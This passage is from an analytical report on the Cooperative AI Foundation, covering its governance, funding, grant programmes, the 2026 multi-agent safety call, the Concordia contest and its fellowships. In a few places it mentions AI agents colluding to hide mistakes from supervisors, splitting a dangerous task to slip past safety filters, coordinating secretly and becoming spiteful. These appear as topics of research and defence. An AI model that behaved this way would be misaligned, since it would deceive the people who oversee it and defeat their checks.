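A few people connect many of these organisations. Dafoe works at Google DeepMind, is president of GovAI and chaired CAIF until May 2025. Clifton worked for both CAIF and the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022, and is now a CAIF trustee and works for its main funder. Conitzer advises CAIF and belongs to the same Oxford institute as Tang, who is a fellow there, according to Columbia University's *Audrey Tang*. Emanuel Tewolde, CoopEval's lead author, is one of Conitzer's doctoral students at FOCAL and has a CAIF fellowship, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025).

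These connections make it easier for the organisations to work together. For instance, DeepMind developed Concordia, and CAIF then built an international contest around it. CAIF also helped set up FOCAL, supported Tewolde's studies there and published his account of CoopEval on its blog. A researcher with a useful result can reach funders, companies and other universities through a few colleagues.

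They also make it harder to tell how much independent support an idea has. If GovAI, Google DeepMind and CAIF all backed the same proposal, it would seem to have three independent supporters, but Dafoe might have influenced all three. Outsiders can partly guard against this influence in research findings by repeating experiments, but they can't check the field's priorities in the same way, because those depend on what its leaders consider important.

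CAIF's seminars suggest that it now draws on a wider group of researchers. Of the seven talks it listed in 2022, five had a speaker who was then, or is now, a CAIF trustee or adviser. CAIF's own staff gave or are due to give three of the fifteen talks listed for June 2025 to November 2026. Google DeepMind researchers gave two others, and the remaining ten speakers came from ten different universities and research institutes, including ones in Cape Town and Singapore. But CAIF chose the speakers, and at least one of the ten, Niklas Lauffer of Berkeley, is a CAIF fellow. The list is therefore better evidence of CAIF's wider contacts than of the field's independence from CAIF.

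Independence matters most when CAIF awards money. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025), a committee that includes outside advisers recommends which applications to accept. The trustees make the final decision on grants above £50,000, and the executive team on smaller ones. CAIF also asks senior researchers to review applications as volunteers. They bring expertise that its six employees could hardly have had, but in such a small field the best-qualified reviewers will often know the applicants.

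The cases of Conitzer and Foerster show how such a conflict could arise. Both are now CAIF advisers, and both their labs received money from its earliest grants. CAIF's list of advisers has no starting dates, so either man may have become an adviser only after his lab received the money. There is no evidence that either took part in the grant decisions.

The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists two CAIF policies on conflicts of interest, one of them specifically for trustees, but gives only their titles. It therefore doesn't show whether an adviser must withdraw when a colleague applies for a grant, or whether Clifton may vote on matters that affect his employer.

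CAIF's trustees are unpaid, and its accounts show no related-party transactions in 2024, which provides some reassurance. In British charity accounts, related parties are mainly trustees, senior managers, their close relatives and organisations they control. A grant to an adviser's university lab would not normally count, so readers can infer little about the advisers from this. Clifton and Graepel joined the board after the period the accounts cover.

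Three of CAIF's five trustees work for Google DeepMind or Macroscopic Ventures, and they would have a majority if they agreed. They may well disagree, and a board without industry experience would know less about the systems CAIF studies. But part of CAIF's work is to warn about dangers from AI agents that companies such as Google develop.

CAIF has been willing to discuss companies to which it has ties. In August 2026 it published an analysis of recent safety incidents by its research strategist, Will Anderson, including some involving OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude. An incident at Google DeepMind would test that willingness more, because two Google DeepMind employees sit on CAIF's board.

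## Who pays for the research, and what has the money bought?

The field's first large sum came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that committed $15 million to CAIF in 2021. The nonprofit later became Polaris Ventures, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on CAIF, and now operates as Macroscopic Ventures.

The nonprofit said on an early website of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) that it supported research on improving the quality of life of future generations and agreed with CAIF's mission. It didn't explain why it had chosen cooperation over other causes that might help future generations.

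The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) judges possible projects by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, as many philanthropists do. The neglectedness criterion differs from normal academic practice, in which several university groups may race to solve the same problem and the winner gets the credit. CAIF has less reason to fund such work, because someone would probably solve the problem without its money.

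### The first grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) made its first major grant, of $500,000, to FOCAL, Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon. It announced at the same time that its own main backer, a Swiss nonprofit, would give the lab another $3 million directly. This made the nonprofit the lab's main backer too. A second early grant, of about $200,000, let Foerster's new lab at Oxford hire a postdoctoral researcher. The lab studies agents that take account of how other agents learn, and may try to influence that learning.

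By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) listed twelve research grants, worth roughly $3.1 million in total. These were the six largest:

| Lead researchers | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon) | $500,000 | Set up FOCAL |
| Gerstenberg and Sadigh (Stanford) | $500,000 | Model how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another |
| Jaques and Levine (Washington and Berkeley) | $450,000 | Measure how LLMs negotiate, deceive and reason about others in conversation |
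| Chakraborty and Wellman (Michigan) | $347,424 | Develop standard measures of how cooperative an agent is |
| Kleiman-Weiner (Washington) | $293,574 | Study how self-interested agents develop cooperative norms |
| Procaccia (Harvard) | $233,264 | Align an AI system with a group of people instead of one person |

Ariel Procaccia's project is an example of the theoretical work. Suppose an AI assistant serves two people. Plan A is worth 9 to the first person and 1 to the second, and plan B is worth 4 to each. Adding the scores puts plan A ahead by 10 to 8. Nash welfare, one of the methods in the project, multiplies the scores instead, which puts plan B ahead by 16 to 9.

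Adding makes the result depend on the scale each person uses, and multiplying avoids this. If the second person had scored everything ten times higher, the totals would favour plan B by 44 to 19. The products would be 160 and 90, so plan B would still win by the same proportion. The assistant therefore doesn't need to know whether one person's 4 expresses a stronger wish than the other's.

CAIF gave a smaller grant of €172,000 to Wolfram Barfuss of the University of Bonn. The project produced *Collective cooperative intelligence*, the paper that brought AI researchers together with ecologists and specialists in complex systems. CAIF deserves some credit for that contact between disciplines.

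The list also shows how small the field was. Nine of the twelve grants went to American universities. Conitzer, Foerster and Natasha Jaques, all of whom now advise CAIF, led projects that received more than a third of the money. This may only be because the leading researchers in a small field are the most likely both to win grants and to become advisers.

### The 2024 grant programme

CAIF set up a new grant programme in 2024. Its strategy that year was to try a broad range of activities, learn what worked and make bolder bets later (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). CAIF therefore kept the scope of its call for proposals "as wide as possible" within its mission, and set four application deadlines during the year.

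A large majority of the proposals were outside even that wide scope. CAIF made three grants, worth about £660,000 in all, and asked two more applicants to revise proposals worth about £170,000. It had budgeted more than twice what it awarded, so the budget must have been above £1.3 million. One of the three successful applicants had revised and resubmitted their proposal, and CAIF attached conditions to the other two grants.

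Some of the grant proposals that the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) received were outside its scope, and many of those within it didn't match its priorities. In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), CAIF mostly blamed itself for failing to explain what cooperative AI was and which parts of it mattered most.

CAIF also criticised its own selection process. Technical staff screened the applications, outside researchers reviewed those that remained, and a committee made up mainly of CAIF's advisers sent recommendations to the trustees. CAIF had wanted outsiders to have a large say because it feared that decisions made by a few people could be biased. But most of the outsiders were volunteers with other jobs, and different people took part in each round, so they had little chance to learn from earlier decisions.

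Doubtful proposals usually went forward to the next stage, where experts spent time on applications with little chance of success. CAIF also wrote detailed comments for many of the people it rejected. Applicants tended to take any comments as encouragement, and some resubmitted proposals that CAIF would have been very unlikely to fund in any form. Several people with promising ideas never reapplied, even though CAIF had encouraged them to.

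For 2025 CAIF changed most of this:

- Applicants had to choose from a list of research areas. CAIF's two priorities were ways to evaluate what AI agents can do in situations that call for cooperation, and what they tend to do.
- They began with a short pre-proposal. Only the best went on to write a full one, and they received reviewers' comments while they could still act on them.
- A new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for a project of up to a year, carried out mainly by one person.
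- CAIF's staff took over the final recommendations. Advisers could still comment on the shortlist and make recommendations of their own.

CAIF expected that rejecting proposals earlier would save about 40% of its effort in the first stages, and accepted that it would sometimes reject a good idea too soon. This is a reasonable trade-off if exceptional proposals are as easy to recognise as CAIF believes. The greater power of the staff is harder to assess, because they know the programme better than occasional volunteers do, but CAIF has given up part of the safeguard against bias that it originally wanted.

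A shortage of suitable researchers could also explain the 2024 results. If only a few dozen people in the world could write a strong proposal on cooperation between AI systems, a clearer call would reduce irrelevant applications without attracting many more good ones.

In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) described five new grants and said it had made four more that year. Two of the five have start dates in 2024 and may belong to the old programme. The other three total only about £150,000, and one of them paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study how interactions between AI agents could threaten international security. CAIF therefore seems to have made more grants in 2025 than in 2024, but without the amounts of the four additional grants it isn't clear whether it spent more.

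The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had planned two grant rounds a year but, according to its *Research Grants 2025*, stopped taking applications after the first deadline. The next call for research proposals on its blog came in June 2026, when it partnered with larger funders.

CAIF has also funded doctoral students. It chose 16 fellows from 150 applications in its first round (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*) and 14 from 240 for 2026 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). CAIF has found it easier to attract good students than fundable research projects, which is consistent with a shortage of established researchers in the field.

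Tilli, who runs CAIF's grants, points out that research grants usually take years to have a measurable effect and that many of CAIF's projects hadn't finished when she wrote her report. The report therefore mainly describes activities and the reasons for expecting them to help.

### Skills that also serve coercion

CAIF has to judge both whether a project is good research and whether it could do harm. Its test is differential progress, which favours research that helps cooperation more than it helps coercion. The test is difficult to apply to research on commitment, for example, because the ability to make commitments can make both promises and threats more credible.

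Suppose a company wants parts worth £15,000 to it, and a supplier can make them for £6,000. They agree on a price of £10,000. If the company's AI agent could refuse to pay once the parts had arrived, a wary supplier wouldn't make them. But if the agent can lock the money in an account that pays out automatically on delivery, the supplier will make the parts. The company gains £5,000 and the supplier gains £4,000.

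Suppose a blackmailer's agent has stolen files from the company and demands £10,000 to keep them secret. Publication would cost the company £30,000, but it would earn the blackmailer nothing and carry some risk of arrest, so the company may reasonably suspect a bluff and refuse to pay. If the agent can arrange to publish the files automatically unless the money arrives, the company's best choice is to pay.

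The agents use the same skill in both cases. In the first it creates £9,000 of value, and in the second it only moves £10,000 from the victim to the blackmailer. Research that made every kind of commitment easier would therefore do badly on CAIF's test. Research on contracts that take effect only if both sides agree would do better, because the victim would have no reason to agree to the blackmailer's terms in advance.

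In most projects the two uses are harder to separate. CAIF's first early-career grant went to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, who is developing ways to measure the coercive abilities of AI systems. Her project starts from the same difficulty, since some abilities that enable coercion, such as making credible commitments, are also essential for cooperation. If she succeeds, CAIF will be able to check whether a piece of research advances cooperation or coercion more. CAIF had already awarded about $3 million by the time of her grant, and must have relied on its reviewers' judgment to tell the two apart.

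A skilled agent may still have bad goals. Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk is using a £74,344 grant to study how an AI model might become spiteful, meaning that it wants others to do badly. She is testing whether a model that has seen more examples of spiteful behaviour in its training data is more likely to adopt this goal later, during reinforcement learning. The results could help developers choose training methods that favour cooperative agents.

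### Does the money also pay for collusion?

People who fund research on cooperation may also be helping AI agents collude. A contract that needs both sides' agreement doesn't protect anyone else. If the pricing agents of two rival shops can make binding agreements, they can agree to raise their prices. That is successful cooperation for the shops, but their customers have no say. Groups of AI agents might similarly cooperate to hide their mistakes from the people who supervise them.

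In reply, CAIF points to the words "for the benefit of all" in its mission, which it takes as a reminder that some advances in cooperative AI may not be good for everyone. On this view, the two shops' agreement is a failure because the customers' losses count too.

CAIF also asks applicants about risks. According to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, it considers whether a student's research could have harmful consequences, such as helping someone build more dangerous systems, and whether the student can reduce the danger. CAIF also funds work on detecting collusion. One 2026 fellow is studying the internal circuits that let AI agents coordinate secretly, and another plans to place decoy agents among other agents to find out whether they will collude.

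This is a good answer to the charge that CAIF ignores the problem, but CAIF can't control how others use the results. A study of how agents coordinate secretly may help one developer detect it and another conceal it. The case for the work depends on defenders gaining more from it than colluders. That is plausible if nobody is yet looking for secret coordination, because a company that doesn't know what to look for can't guard against it.

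The funders of the June 2026 call went further and refused to consider work meant mainly to make agents more capable, including better at cooperating in general, unless it had a clear safety purpose. CAIF was founded to improve cooperative intelligence, so this rule is a considerable change of emphasis. It reduces the risk of funding research that helps agents collude, but it also excludes some of the work CAIF was originally meant to support.

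### The call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents (CAIF, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation that funds science and technology, and ARIA is a British public funding body. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the funding call.

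The smaller grants are for up to $300,000 and the larger ones for $300,000 to $1 million. Projects last one or two years. At the maximum grant size, $10 million would pay for ten larger grants or 33 smaller ones. Universities and nonprofits anywhere could apply until 8 August. Companies could take part in a project but not lead it.

One selection criterion in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem without charitable money. A company has good reasons to make its own agents work together, but less reason to pay for a way to trace failures across several companies' agents, because its competitors would benefit too.

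Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the research agenda in four parts:

- **Test environments.** Researchers need realistic simulations in which many current AI agents deal with one another over long periods, using tools and memory. The funders stress this part because the other three depend on it.
- **The science of agent networks.** A group may be able to do things that no single agent can. For example, safety filters might stop one agent from carrying out a dangerous task, while several agents complete it by taking harmless-looking pieces.
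- **Infrastructure.** Agents need ways to prove who they are, build reputations and make commitments. Human methods may not carry over, because an owner can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start an identical copy under a new name.
- **Oversight and control.** This part includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agents that caused it, and slowing agents down when a network becomes unstable.

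The section on infrastructure directly addresses threats. The funders are especially interested in commitments that each side makes only if the other does the same, and in ways to limit or revoke those commitments. They also want defences against agents that make threats on someone else's behalf.

The funders also ruled out repeated prisoner's dilemmas and similar simple games, unless researchers have a convincing way to apply the results to realistic agents. They excluded AI that helps people cooperate too, although CAIF has supported such work elsewhere, including a $213,707 grant to Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard to develop AI that assists negotiators in humanitarian crises. The funders say they excluded some topics because other channels already support them.

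Three papers inspired the call. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers whether highly capable AI could emerge from networks of specialised agents that each lack general intelligence. ARIA's thesis for its *Scaling Trust* programme argues that secure agreements between agents, without intermediaries, could enable new forms of coordination and keep power from concentrating in one system. The third is CAIF's report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues.

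Each paper came from one of the organisations behind the call, so the agenda combines their existing interests. But the funders also cite a much wider literature going back to 1986 and welcome related proposals that don't match their questions exactly.

They planned to choose the projects in autumn 2026. As of early October, the Cooperative AI Foundation had announced no awards on its *Blog*, where the latest post was dated 9 September. Nobody can judge what this money has bought until there are results.

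### From one main funder to several

Almost all of CAIF's money has come from donations, which made up about £6.73 million of its £6.76 million income in 2022–2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the foundation. CAIF spent about £4.2 million in the same period, leaving a surplus of roughly £2.6 million.

The commission's figures don't identify the donors. If all the donations were instalments of the $15 million commitment, about $6.5 million was still to come at the end of 2024. At the 2024 rate, the last of it would arrive in early 2027. This is a rough estimate, because the funder may have paid some before 2022 and CAIF may have had other donors. For example, the Foresight Institute's *Safe Multi-Agent Scenarios* lists CAIF among the past projects in the institute's grant programme.

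The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) evidently wants more sources of income. Its 2026 advertisement for a chief executive listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties. CAIF has also changed its support for doctoral students. New fellows for 2027 will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition fees or living costs. For a group of 14, these two main budgets would total $106,400 a year. The change could reflect a tighter budget, or a decision to help more students by giving each of them less.

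Relying on one donor is financially risky, because that donor could change its mind and end much of the field's specialist funding. It can also narrow the research. The same nonprofit paid for CAIF and for most of FOCAL, and one of its grantmaking officers now sits on CAIF's board. However, the published grants cover subjects as varied as the psychology of helping and crisis negotiation, so there is little sign that the funder has imposed a narrow agenda.

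The 2026 call spreads the risk for researchers more than for CAIF. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and the money is for research projects, so it may not help CAIF pay its staff. The new funders also aren't fully independent of one another or of CAIF. Google DeepMind and Google.org belong to the same company, and two of CAIF's trustees work at Google DeepMind. Google and Schmidt Sciences had already supported the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million whose other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

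Google's role is the hardest to assess, because Google builds the kind of AI agents the researchers will study. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that no single laboratory can make interacting agents safe and that independent researchers will help keep safety standards transparent. There is a good case for this, because Google's agents will have to deal with its competitors' agents, and the company can't test the whole system alone. It is also fair for companies that profit from AI agents to pay for some of the research into the dangers.

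The agenda includes some criticism of Google. The funders complain that the makers of new protocols for communication between agents tend to put usefulness before security, citing A2A, which Google introduced in 2025. They want researchers to look for weaknesses in such systems, but they would rather strengthen existing protocols than replace them, because they think established ones are hard to displace. That reason is practical, and the approach also suits Google, whose protocol is already in use.

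More importantly, the funders also exclude projects that mainly address the concentration of power or people's unequal access to capable agents. They call this a distinct agenda. A researcher who wanted to know whether customers with cheap agents get worse deals from large companies would probably have to find money elsewhere. Nothing in the call shows that Google asked for the exclusion, but Google is a poor choice of funder for that question because it has so much to lose from the answer.

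OpenAI handled a similar conflict differently in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI said its money would not influence the fund's existing process for choosing projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In the multi-agent call, the partners consider applications together, and the partner funding a project may add limits to the award. Neither CAIF's announcement nor Google DeepMind's gives each partner's share of the $10 million. When the awards appear, the most useful details will be which projects Google is funding and whether it has set any conditions on publication.

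## What do the research field's meetings, contests and courses do?

The research field's first workshop took place in December 2020, more than six months before the field's founders set up CAIF. CAIF has since added seminars, retreats, contests, summer schools and fellowships.

| Event | Dates | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS workshops | December 2020 and December 2021 | 24 papers, then 35 |
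| Online seminars | January–May 2022, and since June 2025 | 7, then 14 by early October 2026 |
| NeurIPS contests | 2023 and 2024 | 197 participants in 2024 |
| Summer schools | Every year since 2023 | Over 65 people in 2025, 45 in 2026 |
| PhD fellowships | Since 2025 | 16 fellows, then 14 |
| Cape Town fellowship | January–April 2026 | 10 fellows |

### Workshops

The founders' first workshop was a serious attempt to get researchers from different disciplines to talk to one another. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the keynote speakers on 12 December 2020 included Hadfield, Fearon and Kraus, who had called for similar research in 1997. Fearon spoke about the difference between playing a game well and designing a better one, an idea that the founding paper had taken from him. The workshop was online, and speakers recorded their talks in advance, which left the live sessions mainly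 for questions and posters.

The themes of the second workshop, on 14 December 2021, were how to give AI systems a reason to cooperate and how systems that already have one can coordinate. The second theme includes "zero-shot" coordination, in which an agent has to work with a partner it has never met. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops*, the organisers also paired junior researchers with senior ones, who commented on papers the juniors planned to submit.

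CAIF lists the accepted papers but not the number of submissions, so the rise from 24 papers to 35 may mean that more researchers applied, or only that the organisers accepted a larger share.

Many of the papers had little to do with mixed motives. One in 2020 was about measuring the difference between two reward functions, the formulas that score a learning system's performance, which is a problem even for a single agent. Another in 2021 was about tuning mobile phone networks. Authors could still publish their papers elsewhere afterwards, so the workshops were partly a showcase for research that people were doing anyway. That is a reasonable way to start a field, but it makes the paper counts a better measure of the name's appeal than of new research.

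The later work of some speakers and authors is a better clue to the workshops' influence. Ariel Procaccia and Dorsa Sadigh gave talks in 2021, and Max Kleiman-Weiner co-wrote one of the papers that the organisers picked for a short talk in 2020. All three later led projects with CAIF grants. The workshops may have drawn them into the field, or the organisers may have chosen people whose work already suited it.

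The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists no NeurIPS workshop after 2021 on its *Events* page, but it ran its contests at the conference in 2023 and 2024. Smaller workshops have continued elsewhere. In March 2026, the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa and the nonprofit AI Safety South Africa co-hosted one where researchers presented work on AI safety, governance and cooperative AI. In August 2026, CAIF published the lessons of another, "Supercooperation", which was about AI and democracy.

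### Seminars and retreats

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists seven online seminars between 20 January and 19 May 2022, and then none until 26 June 2025. It doesn't explain the gap, but its small staff organised two summer schools and two contests before the seminars resumed. The later series has had 14 seminars in under 15 months, and recordings are on YouTube.

The seminar topics have changed as the technology has developed. In 2022, speakers discussed how cooperation might evolve and what machines can learn from human data. Recent speakers have discussed how to detect collusion between agents and how governments should regulate multi-agent systems. The next seminar, on 5 November 2026, is about how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another.

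Barfuss gave the last seminar of 2022, titled "Collective Cooperative Intelligence". Three years later he and his colleagues published a paper with the same title, supported by a CAIF grant. The seminar may have helped him find collaborators or win the grant, but he clearly had the idea before he gave it.

Retreats are for smaller groups of established researchers. CAIF held one in Santa Cruz, California, in summer 2024, and Tilli reports that most participants said it had started new collaborations and helped them clarify their research priorities. She doesn't name the collaborations in her summary, so outsiders can't check whether they led to anything.

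In October 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published notes from a retreat about AI that helps people cooperate. The participants concentrated on public deliberation, in which citizens discuss a policy and may change their minds. They thought AI could speed this up by helping people engage with opposing views. They also saw several dangers:

- A biased system could steer the result.
- Malicious or fanatical people could exploit it.
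- The same tools might help authoritarian governments survive.

The participants also noted that trust in government would make such tools easier to introduce, but that successful tools are one way to build that trust. They therefore proposed starting with low-stakes decisions and moving on to important ones as the tools gained support. They suggested trials in Californian local governments, Taiwan and Estonia.

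The retreat had no obvious effect on the $10 million funding call of June 2026, whose funders excluded AI that helps people cooperate. But CAIF has pursued that subject in other ways, including the "Supercooperation" workshop.

### The Concordia Contest

CAIF's contests test working agents. In 2023, contestants used reinforcement learning to train agents for Melting Pot, a collection of mixed-motive games. The 2024 contest used language models and Concordia, the Google DeepMind software that resembles a tabletop role-playing game. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2024 contest worked and what the organisers found.

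The organisers reasoned that an agent with real cooperative intelligence should be able to cooperate with strangers in situations it hasn't seen before. They ran the contest in four steps:

1. **Building.** Each team wrote code around a language model, for example to store memories, do calculations or enforce rules. All the agents ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so nobody could win by paying for a better one.
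2. **Practice.** Teams tried their agents on public scenarios and received scores.
3. **Evaluation.** The organisers tested the final agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had never seen. They changed the time, the place, the number of players and the other characters.
4. **Play-off.** The best agents then played with one another.

The scenarios came from five settings. In the first, merchants haggle over the price of fruit. In the second, friends choose a pub, and each has a favourite but also wants company. In the third, workers decide whether to strike, and in the fourth, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. The fifth is a reality show whose contestants play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with time to talk before they choose. A "game master" in the software decides what happens when an agent tries to do something.

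Each agent played in two modes. Suppose six workers are considering a strike. In resident mode, copies of the contestant's agent might play five of them, while a character designed by the organisers plays the sixth. If the sixth worker refuses to strike, the scenario tests whether the other five keep cooperating. In visitor mode, one copy of the agent joins five of the organisers' characters. If they already cooperate in some unfamiliar way, the scenario tests whether the agent notices and joins in.

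The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding opportunities that also helped others. A few included uncooperative characters to test whether an agent would let others exploit it.

To compare results, the organisers converted each score to a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in that scenario) to 1 (the highest). If a scenario allows scores from −5 to 15, for example, a score of 5 becomes 0.5. The converted scores still don't show whether 0.5 in a hard scenario is better than 0.6 in an easy one, so the organisers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo ratings are based on which agent does better in each comparison, and an agent rated 100 points above another should do better about 64% of the time. The ratings can be unreliable when agents are close, but three other ranking methods produced the same top three.

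The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Tilli counts 878 submissions, most of which must have been successive versions of the same agents.

The average score was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' own "rational agent", and most did about as well or significantly worse. The agents averaged close to 0.9 in one scenario but scored low in most of the others. Common failures included getting distracted, acting selfishly and losing track of the goal.

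Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it required. Smith and colleagues found that agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings labelled with persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion.

These findings about particular skills are less certain than the overall scores. Every setting except haggling has the persuasion label. If agents did better at haggling for some other reason, such as its simple numerical choices, persuasion would look harder than it is. The statistical model accounts for the overlap between labels, but with only five settings it can't completely separate the labels' effects.

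The contest also doesn't show how well language models in general cooperate. Several teams reported much higher scores during practice than in the evaluation, which suggests they had fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. It was a small model even in 2024, so the average of 0.426 is weak evidence about today's best models.

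### Do ranked contests reward spite?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld argues that most tournaments of this kind have a different problem: their rankings reward contestants for harming one another.

Suppose your agent has 50 points near the end of a tournament and its closest rival has 52. Your agent can give up 1 point to make the rival lose 10. If the organisers pay contestants for each point, your agent should leave the rival alone, because attacking would only cost you money. If they reward the highest rank, it should attack, because it would then finish ahead by 49 to 42. Rewarding rank can therefore favour a spiteful agent in a contest meant to find a cooperative one.

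Rewards for the top few places also encourage risky strategies. A strategy that scores 100 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise averages 10 points, but it can win first prize, while one that reliably scores 90 might never finish above tenth.

Paying for each point would solve both problems, but Oesterheld thinks it is impractical. People could collect money just for entering, and contestants often care more about prestige than prizes. He instead proposes dividing the contestants into two groups. Agents would play only against the other group, and the organisers would rank them only within their own group. Contestants then couldn't rise in the rankings by harming an opponent.

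This would produce less information, because in a contest of 40, each agent would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also bring back the incentive by publishing a combined ranking. The organisers could make this harder by keeping the scores secret, but then nobody else would know whether the runner-up had nearly won or finished far behind.

Oesterheld thinks spite hardly matters in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves. He expects it to matter more in complex games and when there are few contestants. Both conditions applied in the last stage of the Concordia Contest, where a handful of agents played with one another for the top places. In the earlier stage, the agents played with the organisers' characters, who weren't competing for a prize, so the contest already had some of the protection that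 Oesterheld recommends. Smith and colleagues report selfish decisions but often attribute them to the language model, and there is no evidence that any team designed its agent to be spiteful.

### Summer schools

The Cooperative AI Foundation's summer schools last up to five days and bring early-career researchers together with leading figures in the field. Speakers at the first, in 2023, included Brown, Conitzer, Foerster and Leibo. It cost students £249 and working professionals £499, including a hotel, and the foundation offered to waive the fee for people who couldn't pay.

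The second took place in Santa Cruz in June 2024. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Events*, CAIF had many more applicants than places and assessed applicants on five criteria, including potential for impact and motivation.

The largest school with a published attendance was held in Marlow, England, in July 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* describes talks on subjects from game theory to the danger that people will gradually lose control of decisions to AI. Kate Larson, for example, explained when members of a group would do better to leave and form another one. Participants also met speakers in small groups, presented posters and worked on team projects.

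Participants used Pol.is, a website where people propose statements and vote on them, to find out where they agreed. Most agreed that AI systems should be "cautiously cooperative" rather than overly trusting. They disagreed about whether AI systems will need explicit rules for when to cooperate.

*Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* is Chacon-Chamorro's (2025) account of attending the Marlow school. On the last day, her team worked on measuring an AI agent's truthfulness and proposed looking at the relevant information it leaves out. They found such omissions difficult to interpret, because an agent may leave something out by accident, for safety or to gain an advantage. She also valued meeting people with similar research interests.

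The Toronto summer school in August 2026 was smaller and more practical. Its 45 participants spent the second half of the week developing research proposals, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*. They first learned to explain how a project would lead to a useful result, and later looked for weaknesses in one another's plans.

The winning proposal was about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave every party at least as well off whatever would have happened otherwise. Suppose two companies' agents are negotiating over a patent worth £100,000. If they fail to agree, the companies will go to court, where each has an even chance of winning and will pay £20,000 in fees, so going to court is worth £30,000 to each. The companies could agree beforehand to replace any court case with a coin toss, which is worth £50,000 to each.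 If the agents would have reached a deal anyway, nothing changes. The companies don't need to predict whether their agents will agree, but the agents must negotiate exactly as they would have before. If the cheaper alternative made them more stubborn, one company could end up worse off.

Most of the people who won prizes or honourable mentions in Toronto already had CAIF's support. Three of the four members of the winning team were or had been chosen as CAIF PhD fellows, as was Claude Formanek, who won the best poster prize. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, who received an honourable mention, had just finished the Cape Town fellowship. This fits a change in how CAIF describes the school, which used to offer students a grounding in the field. *Events* now describes an advanced programme for people who already work in or study cooperative AI. The school may now do more to connect researchers than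 to recruit them.

### Fellowships and the online course

CAIF has given two figures for applications to its first PhD fellowship programme. It announced 177, but two months later Tilli wrote that there were 150. The higher figure is probably right, because CAIF later said that the 240 applications for 2026 were an increase of 35%, and a rise from 150 would have been 60%. Using the higher figure, CAIF accepted about 9% of applicants for 2025, compared with about 6% for 2026.

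Staff and outside experts assessed the first applicants on the likely impact of their proposals, their academic record and their interest in the subject. Some of the applicants they chose were still master's students, and one, Chandler Smith, was already a research engineer at CAIF. Four of the 30 fellows in the two groups are students of Conitzer or Foerster, who advise CAIF.

For 2026 CAIF also created a higher award for the top 1% of applicants, who can receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. The other fellows receive budgets for conferences and computing, travel to CAIF's events and contact with its researchers.

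The fellows have already produced research. In 2026, Tewolde and his colleagues presented CoopEval at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Smith and Marwa Abdulhai, another fellow, led the paper on the Concordia Contest. How much of this is due to the fellowship is unclear. Tewolde was already a doctoral student in Conitzer's lab and Smith already worked for CAIF, so both would probably have studied cooperation anyway.

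CAIF also supports fellowships that other organisations run. For instance, its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a PIBBSS fellowship in which Aron Vallinder studied cultural evolution among LLM agents, with Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind as his mentor.

The online course is open to a wider audience. CAIF launched it in 2024 and suggested that people use it to prepare for that year's summer school, so that lecturers could spend less time on the basics. Each additional reader costs little, so the course is the easiest of CAIF's programmes to expand. CAIF hasn't reported how many people finish it or what they do next.

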